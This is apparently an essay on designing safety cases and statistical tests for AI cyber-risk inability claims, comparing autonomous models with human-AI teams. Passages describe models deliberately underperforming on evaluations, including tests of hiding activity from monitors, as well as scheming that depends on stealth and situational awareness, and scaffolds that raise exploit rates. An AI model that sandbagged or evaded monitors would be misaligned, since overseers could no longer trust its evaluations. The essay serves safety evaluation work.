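A developer who needs to make claims about both autonomous models and human-AI teams has to support each claim with test results, and the two claims require different assumptions at nearly every stage. The template by Goemans and colleagues shows where these assumptions differ. It starts with a broad objective about cyber risk and narrows that objective, step by step, to a claim that a test can support.

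### From the objective to the test result

The objective is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release and on written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. They list two defeaters for this part of the argument, that harm may arrive faster than monitoring can detect it and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

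For conventional attacks, the developer first chooses between a claim about the model alone and one about a team when it writes the risk models. If the attacker is the data analyst, the claim is about a team. All seven tiers of attacker in the template are people or states, so a developer that wants a claim about the model alone has to leave the attacker out and then specify where the model starts, what it can access and how much it can spend.

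The developer next chooses proxy tasks and a pass mark. For a team claim, the pass mark is based on human performance. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring how well technical non-experts and junior professionals do on the tasks with only an internet search, though they acknowledge that volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. For an autonomous claim, the developer doesn't need this human baseline but has to argue that a model below a certain score could not cause the harm by itself.

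The choice comes up again, where it is easy to miss, when the developer decides how to run the test. In the template's risk model, the claim is that the AI system cannot lift the analyst to the level of a junior professional. But the example given of a claim specific enough to test is that the AI system scored no higher than a junior professional on a set of exercises. This replaces a claim about an analyst using the model with one about the model's own score, which is valid only if the analyst and the model together would do no better than the model alone.

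This assumption belongs in the part of the template where the developer must justify that its evaluation setups suit the risk model. Goemans and colleagues would support that justification with expert input, which seems too weak when the whole team claim depends on the assumption. A developer should state the assumption and show either that people with the analyst's skill can't supply the steps the model lacks, or that their help doesn't improve the results.

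| Step | What an autonomous claim assumes | What a team claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The stated access and budget cover what the model could obtain for itself | Nobody more skilled than the stated attackers will use the model |
| Proxy task | A score on the exercises indicates whether the model could cause the harm alone | The pass mark reflects what people of each skill level can do unaided |
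| Evaluation setup | People gave the agent no information about the task during the run | The participants resemble the attackers, or the model's solo score is a fair guide to the team's |
| Result | The model did its best | The participants did their best, and any control group followed the rules |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. Their template contains six side-claims from the risk model down to the result. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, she would be about 74% sure that all six held (0.95⁶). Adding three more assumptions at the same confidence would reduce this to 63%. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails, so these figures describe only confidence in the argument.

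### Four claims about one model

The lopsided model from the eight-step example does seven steps well and almost always fails the other one. Suppose, using invented limits, that its developer accepts a 5% chance of success per attempt and, on the marginal reading, accepts that an expert may succeed up to 1.5 times as often with the model as without it.

| Claim | What it covers | Limit | True value | Result |
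|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model completes the attack with a stated agent and budget and no human help | 5% | 1% | Holds |
| Novice with the model | A person who can't do any step himself completes the attack with the model | 5% | 1% | Holds |
| Expert, absolute reading | A person who does each step with probability 0.8 completes the attack with the model | 5% | 38% | Fails |
| Expert, marginal reading | The expert's chance with the model, divided by his chance without it | 1.5 | 2.3 | Fails |

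The developer could truthfully publish the claims about the model alone and about novices without saying how much the model helps an expert. A reader who took "the model is unable" to cover everyone who uses it would be badly misled.

Three of these claims hold for the even model, which completes each step with probability 0.56. The absolute claim about the expert fails, as it would for any model, because the expert already succeeds too often without a model's help.

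Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies compare people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone results show when a "team" result is just the model's own work passed on by a person. With experts as participants, such a study would provide the figures for three of the four claims, and the developer would only have to add novices for the fourth.

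Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the ratio of performance with the AI to performance without it, so a novice who goes from 0% to 1% has infinite uplift. They treat an infinite ratio as needing the closest scrutiny, because the model has made someone capable who wasn't before. That is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but a limit on the ratio would be too strict, because a model that raised a novice's chance of success from zero to one in a billion would also exceed it. The novice claim should therefore explicitly use the absolute reading.

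| Claim | Evidence needed | Main defeaters | Events that void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Many runs with the best available agent, after fine-tuning, some with many copies working together | The agent software was poor, the model held back, or it could obtain more access than the test gave it | A better scaffold, a bigger budget, deployment with more access |
| Novice with the model | Runs with a public agent and simple prompts, and a small comparison with and without novices | Volunteers gave up sooner than an attacker would, or the test missed a useful kind of help | A public agent that does the missing step, or users with some skill |
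| Expert, absolute reading | Trials in which experts may use the model however they like | The experts were less able or less motivated than real attackers, or there were too few of them | Experts who learn to use the model better, or who have more time |
| Expert, marginal reading | The same trials, plus experts without the model and a dated list of the tools they had | The control group used AI, or the trial was too small to rule out a large gain | A better scaffold, more practice with the model, or a new baseline date |

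Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval if it doesn't. Auditors can do this more easily if the developer lists in advance the events that would void each claim.

For the lopsided model, whether both passing claims hold depends on the success rate at the weak step. The model completes the seven strong steps together about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), so its overall chance of success reaches 5%, and both claims fail, once the weak step succeeds about 10.5% of the time. A new scaffold could raise it to that rate, and so could a user with a little skill, such as the analyst, who manages the step 40% of the time. The developer can therefore monitor the weak step closely instead of repeating the whole evaluation every month.

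Improvements of this size have happened. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

A test on easy exercises may not reveal how much a scaffold helps. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of a set of hacking puzzles in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% in an older one, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On a live university network, GPT-5 in ARTEMIS beat half of the ten professionals, but in the older scaffold it came last among all participants. A developer who measured the benefit of scaffolding only on the puzzles would have left almost no margin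 for it in a safety case.

The marginal claim depends on a control group, so it has a defeater that the other three don't: people in that group may use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that they can use commercial AI tools after hours and that performance bonuses may tempt them to. They may also get AI help unintentionally, since search engines now include it. Either would make the model look less useful than it is. If half of the experts in the control group secretly used the lopsided model, the group's success rate would rise from 17% to about 28%. The measured ratio would then fall from 2.3 to 1.4, and the developer would accept a false claim.

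### A published claim about the model alone

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument of this kind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argues that severe harm from scheming would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. DeepMind then uses proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacks one or the other. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of the considerations that could defeat it.

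A developer making this kind of argument only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. The argument is much weaker for a human-AI team, because a person who wanted to help the model could tell it where it was running, who was watching and when to stop. The model's lack of situational awareness would then hardly matter. A developer that cited DeepMind's argument in a case about misuse would also have to show that people couldn't supply the missing ability.

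### Who stands in for the attacker?

In all four claims, evaluators or their volunteers take the attacker's place. Clymer and colleagues therefore end their standard inability argument with a requirement for the red team, the people who look for ways to cause harm with the model. The team must be "sufficiently competitive" at this with the model's users and with the AI systems themselves. They acknowledge that any red team will miss some ways to cause harm. To show that its team is good enough, a developer first has to work out who the malicious users might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

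Barnett and Thiergart set a higher standard, arguing that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may have an advantage because they can use a model without refusals and fine-tune it, but a developer who relies on this advantage must also stop attackers from stealing the weights.

When the attacker is a person, the developer can compare the attacker's labour and skill with its evaluators'. Thirty professionals working full time for a month would probably outdo any lone novice and might match a criminal group. They couldn't match a state or everyone working on better agent software, but they can use any improvements that others publish. A developer can therefore test with the best public tools, claim inability for a few months, and repeat the tests before that period ends.

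This works only while the developer holds the weights and can withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it has to allow in advance for every later improvement. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety in such cases, which a developer could demonstrate by showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the attack.

Volunteers may also be poor substitutes for attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI systems. These students might represent a novice attacker fairly well, but a developer can learn little from them about professionals.

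If an inability claim covers only the model, the safety case has to assume that the evaluators can stand in for whoever starts the agent, and that the model's performance in tests represents its performance in use. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this can work if the model has its own goals, because it might use its abilities better than evaluators can get it to. They think tests could in principle assess misuse but can't set an upper limit on what a model can do by itself.

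Fine-tuning on similar tasks removes deliberate underperformance only if the model would also have held back on those tasks. If a model holds back on just one of ten tasks, such as a test of whether it can hide its activity from monitors, and the developer trains it on five chosen at random, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves out that task. The model may then go on failing it on purpose. Putting many versions of the most dangerous tasks in both the training set and the held-out set would help.

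Of the four claims, the autonomous one therefore takes the fewest resources to test, but it may be the hardest to trust when a model is capable enough to scheme. This is less of a problem for weak models. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether the model can plan well enough to find strategies the red team missed.

### How many failures are enough?

The rule of thumb used earlier for novices, that a test with no successes in *n* attempts leaves a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, is too rough for small tests. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

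*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failures | The success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

A developer therefore learns very little when five expert teams all fail. With the lopsided model, where an expert's true success rate is 38%, five experts would all fail about 9% of the time. The developer needs 59 failures in a row to support a 5% limit on the success rate.

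Published trials have often been much smaller than that. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with four to six teams in each condition and two others with eight or ten people. These trials scored the quality of people's work instead of counting successes, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Still, groups of that size couldn't show that success was rare. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI access changes human performance, and discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. If such a study put 55 people in the group with AI and none of them succeeded, the true rate could still be 5.3%.

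A model that meets the limit can also fail the test. The lopsided model succeeds alone about 1% of the time, so it has a 57% chance of completing 59 runs without a success. If the developer plans 93 runs and allows one success, a pass is equally strong evidence against a 5% rate, and the model passes 78% of the time. With 124 runs and two successes allowed, it passes 88% of the time. The developer has to choose one of these plans before starting, because adding runs until the results looked good would eventually pass almost any model near the limit.

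The attempts also have to be independent. Twelve attempts each by five teams are much weaker evidence than one attempt each by 60 teams, because a team that misses the way in once will probably miss it again. Independent runs are easier to get from an agent, but 59 runs on one cyber range set a limit only for that agent on that range. To support a claim about water companies in general, a developer would do better to run the agent once on each of 59 different networks.

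The marginal claim needs far more data, because the developer has to show that the ratio is below 1.5. A small trial will usually find no significant difference between the groups, so that result isn't enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. Suppose a model gives the expert no help, so that both groups succeed 17% of the time. By a standard approximation, the developer would need roughly 370 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 1.5. For the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues consider appropriate in safety work, it would need about 650 in each group.

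A looser limit would need fewer attempts but could miss a serious danger. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that might cause concern. By that standard, a model that raised an expert's chance of success from 17% to 38% would easily pass. A fivefold limit may suit novices who start near zero, but it makes little sense for people who already succeed one time in six.

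### What 59 attempts cost

Agents are much cheaper to test than teams. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour ran for 16 hours, while each professional received a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. Penetration testing companies typically charge $100 to $300 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). The table uses these prices and assumes teams of four and a five-day attempt, the time assumed earlier for an expert who has the model.

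| | One attempt | 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 16 hours at $18 an hour | $288 | about $17,000 |
| Four professionals, ten hours, $2,000 each | $8,000 | $472,000 |
| Four professionals, five eight-hour days at $100 to $300 an hour | $16,000 to $48,000 | $0.9 million to $2.8 million |

The developer would also have to recruit 236 professionals to use a model not yet shown to be safe. If each attempt takes five days, the team trial costs between 55 and 170 times as much as the agent runs. Testing the marginal claim would cost even more. At $60 an hour, 370 attempts by single experts with the model and 370 thirty-day attempts without it would cost about $6 million.

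If the claim is false by a wide margin, a few teams may be enough to show it, without the full trial. With the lopsided model, there is a 91% chance that at least one of five experts succeeds. One success in five wouldn't prove that the true rate is above 5%, but the developer has to prove that it is below 5%, which would then take many more attempts.

### "Team tests cost too much and can't be repeated"

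Critics of team claims can object that testing them is slow as well as expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models advance from week to week, while large human studies can take months to plan, run and analyse. A company that repeated the full study for every new version might never finish its evaluations.

Paskov and colleagues found related problems in their interviews. A company may update a model or change its safety filters halfway through a study, so that participants don't all get the same treatment. If the study were repeated a year later, people would be better at using AI, the control group would have better tools, and the model would probably be different. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the companies' own studies may have other problems that the interviews missed.

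Some of this is simple to fix. The solutions Paskov and colleagues list include versioned snapshots (copies of the model that stay the same throughout the study), standard task libraries, and agreed conventions for what the control group may use. A developer testing its own unreleased model controls the version, so it has less excuse than an outside researcher for letting it change.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to past trials to predict uplift from an AI model's scores on cheap benchmarks. Trials with people would then be run only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a limit. This is a good plan for the long run, but there isn't enough data for it yet. Their review lists nine evaluations with different tasks and designs, and only one has public data. Most participants in past studies also used chatbots, so predictions from those studies might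 not hold for people who use agents.

Developers can save more by starting with the cheap tests described earlier, first with the model alone and then with evaluators supplying the steps it misses. They need a trial with people only if the model fails alone but succeeds with that help.

A developer that still can't afford the trial can leave experts out of its inability claim and use safeguards to protect against their misuse of the model. It can't make a claim that covers experts without the evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* accepts that no formula gives the best size for a study, but warns that this doesn't make small studies sufficient. Similarly, a developer that replaces an expensive team trial with cheaper agent runs has tested a different claim, about what the model can do alone.

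### Would attackers use it?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to capability tests of both autonomous models and human-AI teams. They argue that risk depends on whether a tool works, how often attackers use it, and how much damage they do with it. They point out that researchers spent a decade studying images altered to fool AI systems, yet documented cases of criminals using such images to cause harm are strikingly absent.

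Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own experiment supports the point. They wrote 100 realistic requests for technical help that an attacker might send a chatbot. Three leading models of the time complied with 90 to 99% of the requests and answered 33 to 55% of them correctly. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the danger moderate, because the chatbots mainly sped up techniques that attackers already knew and were of limited use to people without technical knowledge.

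This objection doesn't affect a true inability claim, because if nobody in the stated group can cause the harm with the model, it doesn't matter how many of them try. The objection applies when the claim fails. A developer could then argue that attackers are unlikely to adopt the model, but its safety case would depend on other people's choices, which can change quickly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that building an agent took immense skill and that adoption might spread if that changed. By 2026, criminals were using a few lines of instructions to direct ready-made agents at more than a thousand websites.

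Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the argument that nobody can predict which abilities will become threats, so broad testing serves as an early warning. They agree that their framework is incomplete but answer that researchers still have to set priorities. To help with that, they list reasons why attackers are more likely to adopt a tool: it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more targets, needs little expertise or gets past defences. A developer that can run only one team trial should probably test the kind of attacker to whom these reasons apply most strongly.

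Studying attackers also helps a developer choose its proxy tasks. Many researchers have tested whether models can write convincing phishing emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably wasn't what limited phishers. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and another monitoring group saw a sudden drop when a free service for registering web addresses shut down. The two also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that some scammers write clumsy messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If these arguments are right, a test of fluent writing would measure the wrong skill, whether the model wrote the emails alone or with a person's help.
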